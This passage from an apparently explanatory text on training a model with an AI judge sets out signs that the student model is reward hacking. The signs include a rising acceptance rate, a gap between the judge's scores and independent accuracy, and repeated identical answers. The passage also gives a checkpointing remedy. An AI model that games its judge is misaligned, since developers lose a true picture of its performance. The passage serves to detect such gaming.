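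A judge's acceptance rate can show that its error rates have changed, even without labels. A judge with fixed error rates accepts a share $aT + (1-a)F$ of the answers, which can't exceed $T$ if $J$ is positive. The stronger judge should therefore never accept more than about 80% of a batch. If its acceptance rate climbs to 90%, its error rates have changed. The answers may have become easier to judge, or the student may have found something that the judge always approves. Distinguishing between these explanations requires labelled answers.

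Other signs also justify a pause:

- The judge's scores rise while accuracy on independently graded problems stays flat or falls.
- The same final answer appears for unrelated problems, as with the zeros in the majority-vote experiments.
- Answers become much longer, shorter or harder to read without becoming more accurate.
- The student solves fewer problems at least once in many attempts, even if its first attempts improve.
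- Judges from different families, which used to agree about the student's progress, begin to disagree.

The set of independently graded problems can be small, since about 170 were enough for Shafayat and colleagues. The developer should save the student's parameters at regular intervals and, if accuracy on these problems falls, go back to the version that did best. Because that version was chosen using these problems, its final score has to come from different ones.
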